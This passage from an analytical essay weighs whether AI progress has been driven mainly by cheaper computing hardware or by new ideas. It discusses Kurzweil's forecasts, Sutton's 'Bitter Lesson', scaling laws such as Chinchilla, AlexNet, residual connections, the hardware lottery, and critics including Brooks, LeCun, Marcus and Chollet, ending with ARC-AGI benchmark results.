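The 2005 book thus contains three dates for the same event. The trend in ordinary personal computers gives 2025. Kurzweil moved this to 2020 because he expected people to borrow idle computers over the internet and to use chips designed for one repetitive task, which he thought could do a thousand times more computation for the same money. Both expectations are reasonable, but they make 2020 a forecast of how people would use hardware as well as of its price. The essay's projections from 2000 onwards similarly assume simple neural-network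 calculations. Kurzweil thought these were at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's, which would bring the projected dates forward by about six years.

As with Moravec's forecast, an error in the brain estimate matters little only if prices fall fast. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a requirement a thousand times higher would push his forecast back by about eight years. With price-performance doubling every two and a half years, the delay would be 25 years.

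### Getting the software from the brain

Kurzweil and Moravec both expected human-level ability to come after the hardware, but they differed on where the software would come from. Moravec expected roboticists to work it out by trial and error, at a pace set by their computers. Kurzweil treated software as a separate problem and called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He proposed reverse-engineering the brain by finding out how its regions work and building programs that do the same thing.

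Kurzweil described several ways to scan the brain. Researchers could cut a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection, or use ever better scanners on living people. He expected the most detailed pictures to come from robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries, and thought such robots would be feasible by 2030.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected the software to arrive about a decade after the hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's argument, quotes his forecast that computers with both would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil also bet that a machine would pass by 2029, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024).

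As AI Impacts reconstructs it, Kurzweil's argument for a decade was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware. The objection seems right, because we can predict a date from a doubling time only if we also know how far there is to go, and nobody knew how much data would be enough to understand the brain. The blood-cell-sized robots would also arrive too late to help much with a machine due in 2029.

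Leading AI systems have since acquired their abilities mostly by training on text. If one passes the test by 2029, that will make Kurzweil right about the date, but it won't be evidence for his account of how the software would arrive.

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, when he expects the Singularity, his term for a period of technological change too fast for unaided humans to follow. He calculated that by then the computing hardware produced each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion. By the same calculation, the hardware produced each year would already match the power of all human brains in the early 2030s, and one might expect some disruption then.

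### Did Kurzweil select the evidence?

Kurzweil chose the 49 machines himself. Choosing machines that were unusually good value for their time probably wouldn't affect the overall trend much, provided he did so in every decade. The claimed acceleration is more sensitive to his choices because it depends on comparing growth over short periods. Between 1950 and 1966, for example, doubling every two years gives a 256-fold improvement, whereas doubling every three years gives about a 40-fold improvement. One machine at either end that was unrepresentative by a factor of about six could account for the difference.

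Kurzweil applied his law to "all of technology" and supported it with charts of memory, DNA sequencing, internet use and other fast-growing fields. In *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, an online reviewer of the 2005 book complained that Kurzweil seemed to have cherry-picked these examples and left out the many technologies that had not followed the law.

The Australian economist John Quiggin gave transport as a counterexample to the law in his *Singularity draft review* (2005). Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often at lower speeds. Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. One commenter replied that the delay had more to do with publishing contracts than with technology, but that doesn't explain why Americans were spending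 more time driving. Quiggin expected Kurzweil's supporters to say that slow transport won't matter once people can transmit goods and even minds as information. That reply would concede that the law did not hold for transport. It seems safer to read the law as a claim about information technology, and the hardware forecast requires nothing broader.

### Exponentials end

Critics expected the exponential growth of computing to reach a limit, as the growth of a rabbit population does when it runs out of food in a new habitat. Quiggin noted that transistors were on course to be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years, and that the industry had plans for perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power.

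Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit, as had already happened four times. He expected the next to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms).

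In the comments under Quiggin's review, Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil, saying that anyone predicting a slowdown had a century of data to explain away. He also cited a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Another commenter, abb1, replied that many things go on for hundreds of years and then stop, and that anyone who accepts that a limit exists can only guess where it is.

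Lloyd's calculation is a good answer to the claim that physical limits will soon prevent faster computers. It doesn't show whether a successor will be ready when silicon chips stop improving, or what that successor will cost. Kurzweil's only evidence on those questions was the four earlier transitions from one computing technology to the next. The H100 and its rivals are still silicon integrated circuits, the fifth of his five technologies, and their price-performance has improved at less than half the pace that his curve requires for the 2020s. Computing has continued to get cheaper, as he predicted, but the slower pace is evidence against the acceleration.

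### Does cheaper computing produce more?

Even if Kurzweil were right about prices, useful output might not grow as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example is weather forecasting, where steady improvements need exponentially more computation. If every extra day of reliable forecast took ten times as much computing, a computer a thousand times faster would add only three days.

A double exponential would partly overcome this, because the forecast would lengthen by more each year. But Kurzweil's curve accelerates too slowly to help much. For a fixed budget, the forecast would gain one day every four years around 2000 and about every two years around 2050.

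Quiggin was mainly interested in the economy. He asked how much more computing people buy when its price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is one and total spending stays the same. If they buy three times as much, the elasticity is above one and spending rises by half. If they buy 50% more, the elasticity is below one and spending falls by a quarter.

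If the elasticity is below one, computers end up doing much the same work almost for free, and their contribution to economic growth shrinks towards zero. If it is above one, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth accelerates towards the pace of the computer industry. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth continues at its usual rate of about 3% only if the elasticity stays very close to one. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. He was "unconvinced that the Singularity is near" but would not rule out very rapid growth.

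Kurzweil's derivation depends on exponential growth in spending on computing. If the price elasticity of demand is below one, falling prices reduce that spending, which removes much of what drives the acceleration in his model.

US economic growth has so far stayed close to its old trend. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. One possible reply is that official statistics miss much of the benefit when a service becomes free. Slow growth also doesn't show that machines lack ability, since a machine could pass the Turing test long before businesses had reorganised around it.

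Quiggin republished his review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power as something always 20 years away. He posted it again the following month as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) and applied the argument to AI companies. The price of running AI models was falling quickly and demand was growing fast, but he doubted demand would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought AI was slightly more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than to take over the economy, though "no one can tell for sure".

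## The case from deep learning: general methods win when compute grows

Moravec and Kurzweil both needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, and critics attacked both estimates. The modern form of the hardware view doesn't need one. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of examples. Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the long run, "and by a large margin".

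He explains that available computing power barely changes over the few years of a research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, computation gets much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the others.

Sutton took his examples from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search outperformed programs that encoded human understanding of the game. Go programmers tried for years to avoid search by using human knowledge. Go programs succeeded about twenty years after chess programs, by combining search with self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. In speech recognition, programs based on words, phonemes and the shape of the vocal tract lost to statistical models in the 1970s, and neural networks with even less built-in knowledge later did better still. In computer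 vision, neural networks that learn from pictures replaced programs written to look for edges or cylinders.

Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first. He claims the benefit then levels off and the knowledge can hold back further progress by making a program too complicated to use extra computation well. He says search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation.

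Chess is a less clear example than Sutton's essay suggests, because Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features and IBM employed grandmasters to help refine its play. But later events support Sutton. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and beat Stockfish, a leading program that judged positions by criteria people had written. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games.

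Sutton's claim is weaker than Moravec's. He says which inventions will last, but he gives no dates and does not say that computing power is enough. People still had to invent self-play and the statistical models of speech. In his objection to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that even modern vision networks contain some built-in human knowledge about images. Hanson's suspicion that Moravec had chosen fields limited by computing power also applies to Sutton, who used mostly the same fields.

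### AlexNet and the networks before it

The best-documented test of how far old methods could get on faster machines comes from computer vision. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), a group in Switzerland, asked whether the complicated methods then used to recognise handwritten digits were necessary. They used the plainest kind of neural network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They trained it with backpropagation, a method from the 1970s that works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. The novelty was to run it on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games that does many calculations in parallel. The GPU trained the network about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

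Their best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier method, which was more complex, had misread 39. A difference of four digits could easily be luck, but the plain network was clearly about as good, and a smaller plain network from 2003 had made twice as many errors. Training took 115 hours on the GPU. It would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor, which helps explain why nobody had tried.

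Cireşan and his co-authors concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they thought the future lay in combining both. Their own result also depended on varied training images. The training program continually stretched and rotated the 60,000 training digits, so the same image rarely appeared twice. Without this variation, a network with 12 million weights could have memorised the training set.

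The following year, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues cut the number of misread digits to 31 by combining several such networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011). The group also moved to convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector to every part of a picture. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group, writes in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that a set of these networks beat human performance in a 2011 traffic-sign contest.

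AlexNet made the rest of the field pay attention to deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. Most of AlexNet's components already existed.

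| Ingredient | What it does | Age in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Calculates how each weight should change | From the 1970s, popular after 1986 |
| Convolution | Applies one small detector across the whole picture | From about 1980, trained by backpropagation since 1989 |
| Rectified linear units | Pass on positive signals and block negative ones, which speeds up training | An old idea that caught on in deep networks around 2010 |
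| GPU training | Does many multiplications in parallel | First attempts around 2004, much easier after 2007 |
| ImageNet | Supplies labelled photographs, 1.2 million of them for the contest | From 2009 |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training, so that the network memorises less | New |

Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. If each GPU was forty times as fast as an ordinary processor, as in the digit experiments, a single ordinary processor would have needed more than a year. Memory and training time mainly limited the network's size, and its builders expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve the results without new ideas.

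AlexNet is good evidence that the central methods had been held back by hardware, but weaker evidence that hardware was the only thing holding them back. People also had to collect and label the photographs. Even with 1.2 million examples, the network memorised its training pictures too readily, so it needed dropout, which roughly doubled the number of training steps. That extra computation would have made dropout much less attractive on slower machines.

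### What ten times more compute buys

By 2020 researchers could quantify Sutton's claim, at least for language models, using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. The error, called the loss, measures how well the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

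Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. The loss fell smoothly as compute grew over eight orders of magnitude. In their formula, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050, so ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss, and a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

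Two years later a DeepMind team published the version that most researchers now use. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from fitting the formula to training runs.

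For C4, a large collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and a = b = 0.353. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. With these constants, the best way to use ten times as much compute is to multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.2, which shrinks each of the last two terms by a third. The table starts with 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens. Its last column converts the loss to a typical probability for the correct next token.

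| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.155 | 0.154 | 2.178 | 11.3% |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 630 billion | 0.103 | 0.103 | 2.075 | 12.6% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.069 | 0.068 | 2.006 | 13.4% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 0.046 | 0.046 | 1.960 | 14.1% |

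The first tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 5%, and each further tenfold increase reduces it by two-thirds as much as the one before. No amount of compute would raise the typical probability above 15.4%.

The two teams disagreed about how to use additional compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into larger networks, with about 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as many training tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 had hundreds of billions of weights but only about 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280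 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

Much of the disagreement came from the schedule for adjusting a network's weights. Developers make the adjustments smaller as training proceeds, and a run does best when this schedule matches its length. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Correcting this error, which had led the team to favour larger networks over more text, was itself an algorithmic gain.

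The general shape of the curve is more reliable than its constants. For Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's fitted formula gives an optimal size of 40 billion weights, while another of the team's methods, applied to C4, gives 73 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data to refit the formula. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits Hoffmann's data well, but its predictions get worse as the compute gap between known and predicted runs widens. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no agreed explanation of why loss follows a power law. Long extrapolations therefore depend on an unexplained pattern continuing.

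### Steep diminishing returns

Even if the pattern continues, further progress takes much more compute. When developers divide compute well between weights and tokens, the formula reduces to L = E + K/Cᵏ, where C is training compute, K is a constant and k = ab/(a + b). With the constants for C4, k is 0.176, so halving the avoidable part of the loss takes 51 times as much compute. Halving it again takes about 2,600 times the original amount.

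Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that steady progress therefore depends on repeatedly getting more computation from the same resources. The formula counts arithmetic but not the energy, time and engineering needed to do it, which can fall through better chips, shorter number formats, more efficient networks or better software. Lu models a developer with a fixed yearly energy budget. If efficiency doubles every two years, the avoidable loss falls by about 25% in ten years, compared with about 14% if efficiency doesn't improve.

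Those percentages assume k is 0.063, which is probably too pessimistic. That value is close to Kaplan's 0.050, but Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. With the C4 value, the falls are about 55% and 35%. Efficiency still makes a large difference over a decade, so Lu's main point holds.

The objection weakens the older hardware forecasts more than it weakens Sutton's argument. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a 51-fold increase takes about two and a half years. If compute grew only as fast as chip price-performance, which doubles every two and a half years, the same increase would take about fourteen years. Moravec and Kurzweil relied on computing getting cheaper, but most of the recent growth came from companies spending more, and spending cannot grow at anything like that pace indefinitely.

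### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to OpenAI's GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that small improvements in prediction bring large improvements in ability, which would make diminishing returns in loss matter less. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2 but used much the same design, and its loss stayed close to the predicted curve. Given a few examples of a new task in its input, such as unscrambling words, GPT-3 could often carry on with the task, something GPT-2 mostly could not do. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to do this, and its weights did not change.

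Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that, once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions on more varied data and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that large networks are necessary but researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time.

His argument for the strong version is that the last small reductions in loss require most of what we would call understanding. A model first learns the frequency of letters, then spelling, then which words occur together. Each step lowers the loss a great deal, but the text it produces is still gibberish. Later improvements are much smaller. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, while people predict text at roughly 0.7 bits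 per character. Remembering whether a character in a story is dead lowers the loss even less.

Branwen had also doubted the argument, which had always felt to him "too much like a magic trick", since many methods would produce intelligence in theory but need impossible amounts of computation or data. GPT-3 persuaded him that this one works in practice. But one of his supporting figures seems to be wrong. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 appears to use natural logarithms, as Kaplan's formula does. In the same units, the loss fell from 2.3 to 1.73, or by about a quarter. If anything, that helps his case, because a smaller improvement in loss brought the same new abilities.

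Other readers were unimpressed. Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the early consensus was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, because a much larger model had brought only moderate gains on standard tests. A LessWrong essay, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning.

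The prediction about reasoning has held up poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems have achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, although they still fail at some apparently simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. But those systems differ from GPT-3 in more than size, so their success does not prove the strong hypothesis.

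GPT-3 is harder to dismiss as a selected example than chess was, because language had seemed to require grammar, common sense and knowledge of the world. It also shows a limit of forecasting with scaling laws. They predicted its loss fairly well, but Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers when the new abilities would appear. The strong hypothesis also assumes that somebody has already found a design that works at any size. Branwen thought that recurrent networks, the older kind of language model, would probably have worked too with enough compute, and that the transformer mostly saved money. If he was right, the transformer mainly made these results arrive sooner.

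### Learning by trial and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have scaled up reinforcement learning for language models as well as text prediction. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Most of the additional compute goes into generating the attempts.

OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024 with two charts of scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Scores rose when the company used more compute for reinforcement learning and when it let the model work longer on each question. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one of its models' AIME scores from 15.6% to 71.0%.

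These results fit Sutton's essay well, since reinforcement learning is a general learning method and working on a problem at length resembles search. They also show how one kind of scaling can depend on another. Reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce if the model never solves a problem. DeepSeek started with a large model that had already learned from trillions of tokens of text and could solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning began.

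Running compute also has diminishing returns. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer, then 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, and another 22 raise it only to 99%. If nothing can check the answers, extra attempts help much less, because somebody has to pick out the right one. This may partly explain why Bengio and colleagues found particularly large gains from running compute in mathematics, software engineering and science, where many answers are easy to verify.

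Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a formula for either kind of scaling, so neither yet has one as well established as Hoffmann's equation.

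## The case that ideas were the missing part

Supporters of the ideas view agree that AI needs fast hardware, but claim that the method running on it determines what the hardware can do. They also claim that some of the most useful methods would have run on much older machines if anybody had thought of them. Even making a network bigger takes know-how. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, warns that scaling is harder than people now assume, and that practitioners often know what works without a good theory of why.

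### Brooks's reply to Sutton

Rodney Brooks published *A Better Lesson* (2019) about a week after Sutton's essay. He argued that human ingenuity was still just as important and that researchers had only moved it elsewhere.

Brooks's main example is convolution. The designer of a convolutional network knows that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a picture, and so applies the same detectors everywhere. In AlexNet's first layer, 96 detectors with about 35,000 weights between them cover 3,025 positions. With separate weights for every position, the layer would need about 105 million, and it would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position. Brooks thought that making a network learn from examples that position doesn't matter would increase the computation needed by "many orders of magnitude".

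Brooks made the same argument about data. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Programmers could build in colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to collect and label pictures until the network learns this ability, because people still do the intellectual work. Somebody also has to design a suitable network for most problems.

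Sutton has a good reply about convolution. He acknowledged in his essay that modern networks build in convolution and little else, and later work showed that even convolution was optional. In 2020 Google researchers trained a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and has to learn almost everything else about how pictures work. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million photographs, but slightly better than the best of them when trained on 300 million, using about a quarter of the training compute. Built-in knowledge helped with the smaller dataset and stopped mattering with the larger one, as Sutton predicted, and the network did not need the extra computation that Brooks expected.

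The argument about human work is harder to answer, because a theory of which inventions last does not explain where they come from. Somebody had to invent the transformer, even if Sutton could say that people no longer need fresh insight for each problem now that this one design handles text, pictures and sound.

### Three obstacles and how researchers removed them

Networks with many layers trained badly in the 1990s. Backpropagation sends a correction signal back from the output, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of that layer's units. The usual unit, the sigmoid, maps its input to a number between 0 and 1, and its slope is never more than a quarter. Unless large weights compensate, the signal after ten layers is at most about a millionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991.

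Faster computers helped a little. Schmidhuber, who supervised Hochreiter, wrote in his 2014 history that computers with a million times the power of early 1990s desktops let researchers train a few more layers in reasonable time. This is roughly what one would expect, because if the training signal shrinks fourfold at each layer, ten layers are enough to cancel a millionfold speed-up. Cireşan's group trained digit networks with up to nine hidden layers largely by using more computing power. Rectified linear units address the problem with far less computation, and they would have run well on a 1991 computer. Their slope is exactly 1 for any positive input, so the signal passes through an active unit without shrinking.

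Brute force works much less well for recurrent networks. They read a text one step at a time, and each step acts as another layer. If the signal shrinks by just 10% a step, it falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000 steps, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with memory cells that carry their contents forward by addition, so each step multiplies the signal in a cell by 1 instead of 0.9. Their networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart on 1997 computers. This is probably the best single example for the ideas view, although LSTMs became widely useful for speech and translation only after a decade or more of faster hardware and larger datasets.

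By 2015 researchers had largely dealt with vanishing gradients in image networks, yet very deep networks still did worse than shallower ones. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network used twice as much computation per image and made more errors, even on its own training images. This was odd, because the larger network could have matched the smaller one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged. Training evidently failed to find that solution.

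He's team added residual connections, which make each block of layers output its input plus a learned correction:

output = input + F(input).

If a block has nothing useful to contribute, training only has to push F towards zero. The extra additions take almost no compute, and the 34-layer network's error rate fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. More compute would probably not have been enough, since the problem remained when the team trained the plain networks for three times as many steps.

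Residual connections would also have worked on older machines, at least for small images. Kaiming He's team trained a 56-layer network with these connections on images 32 pixels square, which took roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A good personal computer from 2005, running at a billion operations a second, could have done that in about ten weeks.

Attention fits the ideas view less well. In 2014 neural translation programs read a whole sentence, compressed it into a fixed list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. A 50-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one, and the programs translated long sentences badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program look back at all the source words before it wrote each new one, and learn how much weight to give them. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.8 to 26.8.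 But in the same month a Google team scored above 30 without attention. It used a much larger LSTM, trained for ten days on eight GPUs, and the trick of feeding in the source sentence backwards.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped the step-by-step reading. During training, it processes all the words of a text at once, which keeps thousands of arithmetic units on a GPU busy, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next. Even if Branwen was right that recurrent networks would have worked with enough compute, they used it inefficiently, and the transformer's advantage appears to grow with scale.

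### The hardware lottery

The transformer succeeded partly because it suited GPUs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea that doesn't suit the available tools can look like a failure.

Deep networks were unlucky in this way for decades. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion weights, which learned to recognise cats in frames from YouTube videos. The following year, a group that included Stanford researchers trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs.

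This is a problem for the hardware view, because Moravec and Kurzweil treat units of computation as much alike in their curves. Deep learning needed a particular kind of computation, which became cheap because people bought video games. It is also a problem for the ideas view. Researchers had the idea of deep networks long before 2012, but many of them decided it was wrong because of poor results on unsuitable machines. A method's past failure is therefore not enough to show that the method was bad.

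Brooks had made a related point in 2019. Chip designers were saving power by building chips around particular kinds of network, and he expected this to make other kinds harder to use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the worry to transformers, arguing that as chips come to suit them better, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage at once. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, a diffusion model from the company Inception scored 62% in October 2026 on a set of reasoning puzzles where OpenAI's GPT-6 had scored 95%. The scores don't show whether diffusion did worse because it is a worse method or because it had less money and less suitable chips.

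Hooker has since argued that the returns to scale are fading. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she answered that it is not. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises her evidence. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

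These examples count against scaling less than they seem to, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of weights. Falcon has about 22 times as many weights as the small Llama model, but Meta trained Llama on over four times as much text, so by the usual formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Size also still helps when the method stays the same. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 82% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 68% for the 8-billion-weight version. Hooker's examples are good evidence that methods and data improve quickly, but weaker evidence that another tenfold increase in compute would be wasted.

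### What language models might lack

Some critics go further and argue that language models lack something no amount of scale will supply. They disagree about what it is.

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. He said repeatedly in 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and late that year he left Meta to start a company that takes a different approach. One of his arguments compares what a child sees with what a language model reads. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and roughly two million optic nerve fibres carry perhaps one byte a second each. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model, and the child has learned things about objects and movement that text hardly describes.

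LeCun wants systems that predict what happens next in an abstract description of a scene, without filling in every pixel. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then controlled a robot arm after training on 62 hours of robot recordings. So LeCun also relies on scale, but he disagrees with the leading laboratories about what to scale.

His other well-known argument is that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is 0.999ⁿ. For 10,000 tokens, that is about one in 22,000. The calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning systems often do, and they now solve hard problems with chains of reasoning that long.

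Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the missing part is symbolic reasoning, or applying explicit rules to variables as a computer program does. Before GPT-4's release, he suggested in *What game over for the latest paradigm* that some important tasks "might simply not scale". His most vivid example was a study of implied meaning, such as how "I wore gloves" can mean "I left no fingerprints". That example has not held up, because a later version of the study found that GPT-4 matched the average person when it reasoned step by step.

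In 2025 Marcus pointed to an Apple study in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With ten discs, it takes at least 1,023 moves. Defenders of the models replied that listing so many moves mainly tests persistence, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle. Marcus regards running such programs as symbolic reasoning, so he counted these successes as support for his view. But if a trained network can produce the symbolic part itself, researchers don't need to build it in, and his objection matters much less in practice.

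François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks language models mostly apply what they have memorised, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprints his remark from an earlier podcast that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, because everyone now worked on language models. Chollet's view is easier to test than those of the other two critics because he designed a test for it.

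### The ARC-AGI scores

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers should not help.

For several years this worked as he intended. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although training compute had grown roughly a hundredfold. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning system, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute.

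The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Ordinary language models scored 0% on it and reasoning systems only a few per cent. The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs a contest for small systems that work offline. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best of the 1,455 teams in 2025 scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next year's winner scored 91.25%.

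ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%.

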